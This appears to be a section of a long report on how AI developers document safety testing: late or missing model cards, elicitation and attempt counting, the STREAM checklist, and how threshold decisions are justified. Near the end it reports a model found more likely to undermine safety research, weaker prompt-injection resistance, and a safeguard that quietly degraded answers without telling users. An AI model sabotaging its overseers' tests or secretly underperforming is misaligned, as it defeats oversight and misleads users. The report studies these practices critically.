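The March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro were similar, though the May version was better at programming, scoring 75.6% on one coding benchmark against 70.4% for the March version. Google judged that the earlier results still applied to the May version except in cybersecurity, where the March version had reached the alert threshold, so it repeated part of the cybersecurity testing. The May version solved 22 of the 48 exercises and the March version 21. A second full report would probably have added little in this case, though one comparison can't establish a general rule.

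Google was much quicker with its next generation of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November 2025, the month the model launched. In December, the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on that report instead of presenting a new assessment, on the grounds that Flash was less capable than Pro. This is a good reason, and readers can roughly check it by comparing the two models' benchmark scores.

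The reasoning became harder to check in May 2026. Google DeepMind's seven-page *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) treats the model as part of the Gemini 3 series, although it is numbered 3.5. Google relied on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it described as its most generally capable model at the time. It acknowledged that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding", but wrote that the model lacked "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" relevant to severe risks. The card doesn't include the scores behind this comparison, so readers have to take it on trust. Google also ran extra cybersecurity tests because earlier models in the series had reached the alert threshold. It reported that 3.5 Flash was below the critical level, but again gave no scores.

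The Gemini 3.5 Flash model card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for known limitations. Creative Collaboration's *Google won't say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (2026) criticized Google for including nothing in the new card about hallucination (making up facts) or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on both, and Google had just made 3.5 Flash a default model. A general warning about hallucination in the older card would not show how often the new model hallucinates.

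In July 2026 critics remarked that Gemini 3.5 had no safety report comparable to those for other leading models. They were right that it had no long report; a late July copy of Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists only one, for Gemini 3 Pro. But a short card for 3.5 Flash had been public since May, and the larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, hadn't been released, so a report on it wasn't yet late. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* (2026), citing Bloomberg, attributed the model's delay to a push to improve its coding.

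Google doesn't seem to have followed up with a long report on Gemini 3.5. Its index, which has entries as recent as November 5, 2026, doesn't list a Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the next long report, came out in October, about five months after 3.5 Flash, and runs to more than 90 pages. It covers a new generation, so readers assessing severe risks from 3.5 Flash still have to work from the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

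### Deep research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Before Google's delay, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published the system card weeks later. In the meantime, OpenAI answered some of Transformer's questions about safety testing, which suggests it had done at least part of the testing but hadn't yet written it up for the public. Because the tool was a new product, the dispute was only about timing.

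In April 2025, OpenAI decided that no safety report was due for GPT-4.1. It said the model wasn't at the frontier because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, scored higher on many benchmarks. Later that week, it published a safety report on o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's comparison was sound. Google's May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes published scores for both GPT-4.1 and o3, and o3 did better on all six benchmarks that the two had in common. On a set of difficult science questions, o3 scored 83.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%.

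But none of those six benchmarks tests for dangerous abilities, and a model that is worse at science questions could still be more willing to answer harmful ones. OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that GPT-4o had shown some risks in its safety tests, at levels OpenAI considered acceptable, and that nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were higher. Google was in much the same position with Gemini 3 Flash, and it used a short passage in the model's card to name the stronger model and the report it was relying on. OpenAI could have done this for GPT-4.1 with very little effort once it had published its report on o3.

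xAI could not have used OpenAI's excuse for Grok 4. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company credits the model's reasoning and tool use with "new state-of-the-art performance" on difficult academic and industry benchmarks. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the card is dated August 20. xAI wasn't one of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023, but it did sign the Seoul commitments.

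| System | Public release | Report | Lag | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research | February 2025 | System card | Weeks | None reported |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Six-page card, April 17 | 23 days | "Experimental" release |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Card with dangerous-capability results, by May 9 | At most 45 days | None reported |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Technical report, late June | About three months | One report per family, after full release |
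| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | No report planned | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card dated August 20 | Three to seven weeks | None reported |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Short card, May 2026 | Little or none | Severe-risk results carried over from Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Developers published every late report within about three months. That delay matters more now because developers replace their models more often. Google's index has cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash dated July 21, August 13 and September 2, 2026. At that pace, a report that took three months would describe a model about four versions old.

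### Nine Chinese developers

These disputes are about companies that usually publish something. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at nine leading Chinese developers and found that they rarely do. The firm reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes the findings, which Reuters reported in October:

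| Public safety information | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published result that matches the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases apparently had some safety disclosure, but SemiAnalysis could not match any result to the model. Of the 31 releases with a matching result, 22 had no such result available at launch.

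The count covers only what the companies published, and they may have tested many more of these models in private. It also probably makes the gap look wider than it is for the most capable models. A company that releases a model in ten sizes and reports on only the largest would score 10%, though its report might cover the most dangerous version. Some of the releases date from 2021, before safety reports of this kind were common anywhere. Counting American companies' releases the same way would help in judging the gap, since Google's rule of one detailed report per model family would lower its score too.

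Still, variants can't easily explain a figure this low. The nine companies published a matching result for about one release in 28, and had one ready at launch for about one in 95. Most of them never made the promises that Google's critics cite, although Z.AI signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. Several of the nine, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also let people download their models' weights, so they can't recall the copies people already have if later tests go badly, whereas Google could have withdrawn Gemini 2.5 Pro.

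## How hard did the testers try? Disclosure of elicitation

A developer can publish a card on launch day, test the exact version it releases and still underestimate the model because its tests were poor. A model may fail a hacking exercise because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it no terminal, stopped it too early or marked a correct answer wrong over its format. All of these failures lower the score by the same amount, but an attacker with a few weeks to spare could fix everything except the lack of skill.

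High scores are therefore better evidence of a model's abilities than low scores. A model that solves a task can do it, however careless the testers were, unless it cheated or had seen the answer. A failure shows only that the model failed under that set-up. A developer that cites a low score as evidence that a model is safe has to show that a determined attacker wouldn't have done much better. If six researchers spent two months trying to draw a skill out of the model and couldn't, an amateur probably can't either, but one engineer's failure after an afternoon isn't enough to tell.

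The testing nonprofit METR found that neither of two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, did better on its tests than the best public model it had already evaluated. But METR wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", because small changes to the scaffold had raised the scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single technique, such as training a model to use tools or having it reason step by step, could raise its benchmark scores enough to rival those of a significantly larger model.

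More effort by testers doesn't always raise a model's scores. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) compared scores on four biology tests at different thinking lengths and found that longer thinking improved only one of them. When a developer doesn't publish such a comparison, readers can't tell whether more effort would have raised the scores.

### One attempt or ten

The number of attempts is the easiest part of elicitation to measure. Pass@k is the probability that a model solves a task at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, it fails ten independent attempts in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so its pass@10 is about 65%.

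| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 29 | 95% |

A model's pass@10 on a whole test also depends on how its successes are spread across the tasks. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt has a pass@10 of about 65%. A model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 10%, but its pass@10 is only 10% because extra attempts add nothing. A reader who sees only the average can't tell these two models apart.

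Real results usually fall between the two. In the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on one attempt and 90.5% within five. If every task had been equally hard, five attempts would have brought it to 99.6%. Extra attempts helped a lot, but some tasks were apparently beyond the model.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that someone could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. In June 2025 the critic Zach Stein-Perlman recalled this plan in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He agreed with the reasoning but objected that Anthropic and OpenAI now gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Even with ten tries, a model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing every try.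 Testers would need 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The term "one attempt" can be misleading, because testers may run a task many times and average the results. This estimates the single-attempt success rate more precisely, but it doesn't credit the model with its best attempt. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42 hard programming problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. Over 20 attempts, the model solved an average of 9.65 problems, or 23%, against a threshold of 50%. Its pass@10, the share of problems it would be expected to solve at least once in ten attempts, could have been anywhere from 23% to 93%, depending on how the successes were spread across problems. Anthropic had the data to calculate this, but the threshold was whether the model could "reliably" do most such tasks, and an average suits that question.

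Another result in the same card was closer to the cut-off. Anthropic asked the model to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file, and 4 of 30 trials (13%) reached the required quality, below the 20% cut-off. At that rate, the model would succeed at least once in ten tries about 76% of the time, so it would probably have passed under the old rule. With only 30 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%, which includes the cut-off.

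Anthropic used more elaborate methods for some of the scores it advertised at the model's launch. According to the forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* (2025), the model wrote 256 answers to each question on two science and mathematics benchmarks, and a separate scoring model picked the best. On SWE-bench Verified, the source of the 42 hard problems, Anthropic generated many solutions, discarded those that failed visible tests and submitted the best of the rest. It also published ordinary single-attempt scores, so customers could see the difference. Anthropic doesn't mention picking the best solution in its account of the safety test.

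Extra attempts help most when the user can recognize a success, as a programmer usually can. Someone with ten different laboratory protocols may need weeks to test each one, so pass@10 would probably exaggerate how much the model helps them. Repeated attempts can still help a user who can't check the answers. In scores that Google DeepMind collected for its Gemini 2.5 Pro card, xAI's Grok 3 got 77.3% on a mathematics competition when it answered each problem once and 93.3% when testers took the most common of 64 answers.

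In that card, Google labeled its own benchmark scores as single-attempt results and reported other companies' multiple-attempt scores separately. It disclosed attempts less consistently for tests of dangerous abilities. In tests of whether the model understands and can change its own situation, Google reported 50 trials and no successes on 8 of the 11 challenges. This implies that the model succeeded at least once on the other three, though Google's summary counts only two as solved. For the cybersecurity tests, where the model had reached an alert threshold, Google didn't state the number of attempts.

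### The same model with different scores

Most of Stein-Perlman's critique is about risk conclusions that developers don't explain, but he also gave three examples of scores that changed a great deal with the testing method. Two of them involve RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, each of which takes a skilled person several hours. Anthropic says a score of 0 matches a starting solution given to the model and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution.

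According to Stein-Perlman, METR scored an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.51 on part of RE-Bench, and Anthropic later scored it at 0.21. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24, an increase of 0.03, which is a tenth of the difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for the earlier model.

Anthropic reports the 0.24 in its card and names the four tasks it used. It warns that its scores are "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure. It says it hopes to reduce these differences but doesn't describe them. Its general account of elicitation for this group of tests mentions tools, prompts revised after studying failures, and an external memory. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse than METR's. He allowed that there might be a good reason but thought Anthropic should have given it.

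The second RE-Bench example suggests that the gap between 0.21 and 0.51 may instead come from how attempts were counted. Stein-Perlman reported that Google DeepMind first scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 0.15 and later, after counting several attempts, at about 0.72. Google DeepMind's updated card of May 9, 2025 gives the figure as 0.73 and explains only that the result was recalculated "using METR's methodology", apparently without running the model again. If METR's method of counting can raise a score from 0.15 to 0.73, it could also account for much of the gap between 0.21 and 0.51. Anthropic's testers may have tried as hard as METR's and then averaged the attempts, while METR gave credit for the better ones.

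Google corrected the score but left its argument unchanged. The card still lists the model's performance as roughly 10–30% of a human expert's, and Google still relies on the model's "poor median performance" to conclude that it probably couldn't speed up AI research much. Both figures can be right, since the best of several attempts may be good even if a typical one is poor. But researchers can run the model several times and keep the best program, so the higher score is probably a better guide to how much it would help them. The conclusion may still hold, because the new score of 0.73 is below the human reference and Google had left out two of the seven tasks, which required internet access. However, Google needed to argue this from the new score and explain how many attempts went into it.

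Stein-Perlman's remaining example, which shows the largest rise in scores, involves Meta. Meta had published a set of cybersecurity tests on which language models scored poorly, and concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense in their present state. Other researchers repeated the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools. AI Lab Watch reported that the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. In a later version of the tests, Meta acknowledged the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept its method. Stein-Perlman accepted that the model didn't have dangerous cyber abilities, but objected that Meta had based this conclusion on scores that couldn't support it.

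These three cases show that the testing method can change a score by far more than the usual difference between one model and the next, but they don't show how common the problem is. Stein-Perlman called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that public information made a systematic analysis impossible. He also concluded that models' reported abilities are "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than their real ones. That may be true of many reports, but three selected cases can't establish it, especially if two of them are partly about how to count attempts.

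No one who replied to the LessWrong copy of the critique claimed to speak for a developer. One commenter wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software flaws, some of which the commenter was in the process of disclosing, and that testers who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill. Another argued that weak elicitation matters less because benchmark tasks are short and need little memory, which makes models look more useful than they are in real work. This is a reasonable point about benchmarks, but it doesn't make a low score reliable. A reader who doesn't know how much weak elicitation understates a model's ability, or how much short tasks overstate it, can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

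Stein-Perlman himself added in a comment that he doubted better tests would change much, because he didn't expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions in practice.

RE-Bench has since become much less useful for ruling anything out. A page from Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, based on METR's published logs, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 0.97, though this pass-or-fail measure isn't comparable with the scores from 2025. Once a model scores near the top of a test, better elicitation can't reveal much more, so testers have to move to harder tasks, where the same questions about effort come up again.

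### What a full account contains

In STREAM's criterion for elicitation, McCaslin and colleagues distinguish a minimum, which earns partial credit, from a full account:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A brief description | How the testers designed them, with examples if possible |
| Attempts and sampling | The strategy, such as taking the best of several answers | Settings such as temperature |
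| Tools and scaffold | Whether the model had any, and for agent tests a general description | A highly detailed description |
| Extra training for the test | A description, if the testers did any | The data they used |
| Resources | None | The maximum time or length of answer |

The minimum is modest, and a developer can describe its standard set-up once and then note exceptions. McCaslin and colleagues ask for more detail because outsiders can't easily verify that testers have brought out a model's full ability. With a detailed description, they can at least compare the method with good practice and with what a real attacker might manage. "Custom fine-tuning" is too vague for this, because it could mean training on a few dozen general questions or on thousands of expert laboratory protocols, which could have very different effects.

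In STREAM's invented example, the testers generate five answers to each question and keep the best. They double the normal limit on answer length and allow 120 seconds of computing time, compared with 30 for customers. Six researchers work on elicitation for eight weeks. Before the main test, they try the model on a sample of questions and check the transcripts for failures caused by the set-up. A reader could give some weight to a low score obtained after this much effort.

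Reading transcripts matters because a failed attempt often makes a fault in the set-up obvious. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card includes an appendix on such checks. On RE-Bench, Google's staff read the best, median and worst attempts. For each group of cybersecurity tests, they read at least one successful attempt, or an unsuccessful one if none had succeeded. Reading successful attempts is a good way to catch cheating, but signs of weak elicitation appear mostly in the failed ones.

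STREAM also asks developers to publish results under different testing conditions, or to explain why they didn't test any. In the invented results where a model's average rises from 47.3% to 63.7%, the better scaffold alone raises it to 52.6%, about a third of the total gain. A reader can also see that the score was still rising when the testers stopped. Publishing several scores makes it harder for a developer to report only the one that suits its argument.

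### Three reports against the checklist

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Google they used the June 27 version, which the company had three months to add detail to. All three reports predate STREAM, so the developers couldn't have written them with the checklist in mind.

The researchers graded each chemical and biological benchmark in a report separately, except on the criteria for interpreting results, which they graded once per report. A report partially satisfied a criterion if it met all of STREAM's minimum requirements for it, and satisfied the criterion if it also met all or most of the requirements for full credit. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

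For most of the tests, two analysts worked independently, recording the passage that supported each judgment and a short reason. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. They had less time for the Gemini report, so only one analyst graded it at first, though all three later reviewed it. They sent their judgments to each company's safety team and considered any objections before completing the grades. This let the companies point out details the analysts had missed, a real risk with reports of a hundred pages or more.

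| Report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Selected LAB-Bench tests (its highest count) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test, and a test of weapons-related knowledge (its highest count) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

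Reed and colleagues also took the best grade that any test in any report earned on each criterion. By this measure, the developers together at least partially satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them in full, which is much better than any single test in the table. On the virology test, for example, Google gave margins of error and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores, but none of the three gave both. Each company could have improved its report by copying something a competitor already did.

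No report met the other seven criteria, even in part. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: an example question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The reports contained some basic information about elicitation, but no test's description covered everything in STREAM's minimum.

The researchers suggest that developers may not have thought these details were important, or may have withheld them because they could help attackers or had commercial value. Commercial value is a plausible reason to withhold a scaffold that took months to build, but a weaker one for not stating whether the model had web access or how many answers it gave.

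The comparison has several weaknesses. Its three authors also helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently. Every criterion counts equally in the totals, although omitting details of elicitation can undermine a safety claim and omitting how the testers recruited their graders usually doesn't. The comparison covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, leaving out attacks by expert testers and trials that measure how much a model helps people, which can be among the most informative evidence in a card. It would have given no credit for a trial like the one Anthropic described in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, however well the developer described it. In that trial, people had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and outside participants averaged 24% without the model and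 50% with it.

These weaknesses make the ranking of the companies less reliable. They matter less for the elicitation finding, because all three reports fell short on elicitation and the companies had the chance to object.

### A test format that hid an improvement

The choice of test format can also hide progress. SecureBio's virology test asks a model to find the mistakes in laboratory work. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. In SecureBio's harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

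In the harder format, a model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With five statements, a random guess would be right about one time in 31, compared with one in five in the easier format. Partial knowledge also helps less. A model can get full marks in the easier format by ruling out four bad options, even if it doesn't understand the remaining one, but in the harder format it gets the question wrong if it misjudges a single statement.

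Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest score the easier format allowed. If so, o3 could not have scored much higher, even if it was the better model. The two sets of scores aren't perfectly comparable, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. But both sets compare the same two models, and only one set shows a difference.

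OpenAI reported results from the easier format, which produced higher scores but made o3 look no better than o1. A reader of its report would have concluded that the models' progress in virology had stalled, when o3 was about a quarter better than o1 on the harder version. Hiding that improvement matters to anyone trying to predict when the next model will be dangerous.

SecureBio hadn't yet recommended the harder format when OpenAI published its report, but Anthropic had used it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet two months earlier and described it as the most challenging variant. Anthropic also noted that developers were sharing the test through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI could probably have run both formats, or at least warned readers that the easier one might be close to its limit.

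### Has reporting improved since?

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for 2026 system cards, so there is no direct comparison with the spring 2025 results. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they hadn't graded any earlier reports to test this.

Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 disclosed the number of attempts in several cybersecurity tests, which Google had left out a year earlier. But two months later, Reuel and colleagues found that almost all published results, mostly from general benchmarks, lacked at least one basic setting. Developers may be describing their most important safety tests better while other published results remain poorly documented.

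Some outside testers now publish more about their own conditions. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio says it had access from April 2 to April 9, 2026. About a week is enough to run existing tests but leaves little time to develop new ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The high scores SecureBio found are still good evidence, because limited time can't make a model look more capable than it is, but low scores would have been much less reassuring.

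For a later model, OpenAI suggested ways to bring out its full ability, while SecureBio kept control of the methodology, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). This is sensible, since the developer usually knows best which prompts and tools suit a new model. But an outside result may then partly depend on how good the developer's suggestions were, so it helps that SecureBio disclosed them and describes its methods in detail in the full report. SecureBio says it follows AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent testers, as well as its own rules, and has published reports separately from the developers.

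Developers who want to keep a scaffold or a set of prompts secret could still make their claims easier to check later. Reuel and colleagues list cryptographic commitments among the methods for such cases. A developer would publish a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, on the day it releases its results. An auditor who later received the file could recalculate the hash and confirm that the file hadn't changed. The hash wouldn't show that the testers had used the file or had tried hard enough, but it would stop a developer from improving its account of the testing after someone questioned the score.

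## Can outsiders check a threshold decision?

Outsiders can check a threshold decision only if the developer publishes the reasoning behind it. A reader may know exactly how the developer ran a test and still not know whether the model is dangerous. To decide from a score whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to choose what to compare the score with, how high is too high, and how much weight to give the test.

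### From score to decision

Suppose a model scores 62% on a test of troubleshooting in a virology laboratory. That score means little without a comparison point, such as the 55% that human experts average on the same questions. The developer also needs a rule for what counts as dangerous, for example that a model which beats the experts on three out of four such tests could probably help a novice make a weapon. Staff then judge whether the rule fits this model, which may have done well on written questions but kept inventing reagents in longer exercises. Finally, the company's leaders decide whether to treat the model as having reached the threshold.

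An outsider who knows the result, the comparison point and the rule can retrace the developer's reasoning. If the model beat the experts on all four tests and the developer still placed it below the threshold, someone's judgment must have overridden the rule, and the outsider can ask why. Without the rule, the same scores could fit either decision. The developer also has to set the rule before testing, because anyone who has already seen a score of 62% can find a reason to set the threshold at 65%.

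Most biology tests measure knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for making a weapon, so a low score can help rule out danger but a high score doesn't prove it. The developer of a high-scoring model may well be right that the model isn't dangerous, but it needs evidence other than those scores, and readers need to know what that evidence is.

### High scores and no stated limit

Zach Stein-Perlman's main complaint in his 2025 critique for AI Lab Watch was that developers didn't explain the reasoning behind their threshold decisions. He looked at three companies' biology and cybersecurity tests and found that none of the companies had stated what result would change its conclusion.

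| Developer and area | What the developer reported | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | o3 matched or beat experts on three of four tests and neared the top of the other | Close to the High threshold, but below it |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores | No dangerous capability |
| Anthropic, biology | Claude Sonnet 4's scores, many with thresholds but few with explanations | Below the level that requires stronger safeguards |
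| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Deep research solved 70% of professional-level exercises | No dangerous capability |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Fairly low scores | No dangerous capability |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4 solved two of four network exercises | No dangerous capability |

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, but didn't explain how it knew that they could not already do so. Google DeepMind justified its threshold decision by saying that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't "consistently or completely" help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than a human expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

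Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards because the model might have dangerous biological abilities, but decided that Sonnet 4 didn't need them. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was the less capable of the two, which is weak support because a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic had dropped a caveat about LAB-Bench, a biology test. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had written that the test had become too easy to rule anything out. It reported that the Claude 4 models were below the test's threshold without repeating that warning.

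The cybersecurity examples are more mixed. OpenAI's statement that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional exercises is hard to reconcile with a score of 70% unless OpenAI explains what would be sufficient. But it also gave a reason that readers can follow, which is that the models couldn't get through realistic simulated networks unless testers gave them code for the solution. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google's scores were low enough to suggest safety, and objected only that Google hadn't published its thresholds.

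Anthropic's numbers were too small to be strong evidence either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of the four network exercises, and Opus 4 solved two. If the models were equally good and had two successes in eight attempts between them, both successes would go to Opus 4 about one time in five. Anthropic also called three larger simulated networks key indicators, but for these it reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two of the three.

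Stein-Perlman showed that the companies had left out a step, but not that they had reached the wrong answer. He thought the omission "should be easy" to fix. Reed and colleagues found the same omission in all three reports they graded.

A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can avoid the dispute by treating it as if it had, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI later did with GPT-5. This works well when the safeguards already exist and don't cost much, but it doesn't help outsiders check the next model that a developer places below the threshold.

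### Sixteen employees

Judgment matters more once a model passes the tests a developer used to rule out danger. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. To decide whether the model could automate AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

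The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer above the lowest, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also said it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future".

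METR found that this summary was wrong about one respondent, who had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) considered the miscount a significant problem in its original review but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The other objections concern the survey's design. An employee who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague had to choose the same answer as one who saw no chance. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the key table covered abilities "we don't expect to see", which might have nudged people towards low answers. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because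 its controlled trials with programmers had suggested that they can't.

Contacting only the five people who gave worrying answers was a problem even if nobody pressed them to change those answers, and METR had no reason to think anyone did. Suppose two of the 16 misread the question, one in each direction. Following up only on worrying answers would correct the mistake that made the model look more capable and leave in the count the one that made it look less capable. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16.

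The survey also needed a rule for interpreting its results. Five "yes" answers out of 16 is far from a majority, but it is a lot if one well-founded "yes" from an experienced researcher should be enough to prompt a second review. A reader who knew the rule in advance could have told whether the follow-up changed the decision or only made the result neater.

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, along with months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a risky field of science. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use when it made its decision, because it hadn't yet released the model.

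Anthropic has continued to rely partly on judgment. For Mythos 5.1's biology determination in September 2026, it combined formal tests with red teaming, tabletop exercises and surveys of people with relevant knowledge. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations, and no single test score prompted it.

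Anthropic has good reason to consider its staff's opinions, since a test that every new model passes can't separate a useful assistant from a replacement for a researcher, and experienced staff may notice weaknesses that no benchmark measures. But outsiders can't rerun those opinions as they can a benchmark. The dispute over the autonomy of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which features in the first complaints under SB 53, raises a similar difficulty.

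### What Simula could check from the card alone

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, tested how much an outsider can check from the documents alone. Their review, summarized in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, compared the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how open and checkable the reporting was but didn't evaluate the models.

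Simula concluded that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results. Some depended on the company's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others needed very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't select. Simula found similar practices at other frontier developers.

Access was a further obstacle. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers using Anthropic's coding tool had to search a separate log to find out whether Fable 5 or its older fallback model had answered. When Simula published its summary, nobody could use either model because Anthropic had withdrawn both after a US export-control order.

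Simula's most serious charge was that Anthropic had disclosed three safety problems in the card quietly, under a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, which Simula defines as working against attempts to test the model's own behavior. Simula also reported that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) and at handling the risk of self-harm. Simula called the quiet disclosure the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

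In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". That statement and the UK result can both be true. In a hypothetical audit that averages 20 kinds of bad behavior, one could rise from 1% to 7% without changing the average if each of the others fell by about a third of a percentage point. A reader who saw only the overall level would miss the change that most affects whether the other results can be trusted, since a model that undermines safety research could also undermine the tests.

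Simula's summary gives a sevenfold increase but not the starting rate, and an increase from 0.1% is much less alarming than one from 5%. The researchers also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so they treated the problem as industry-wide.

They criticized Anthropic in particular for no longer disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions in its tests. They also criticized it for adding a safeguard, apparently the one on work to develop frontier AI models, that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic later revised that safeguard. According to the card's change log, it now hands the request to an Opus model, much as Fable 5's other safeguards do.

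Simula still rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination. The researchers could find the regressions only because Anthropic had published them.

### METR's review of the "low risk" conclusion

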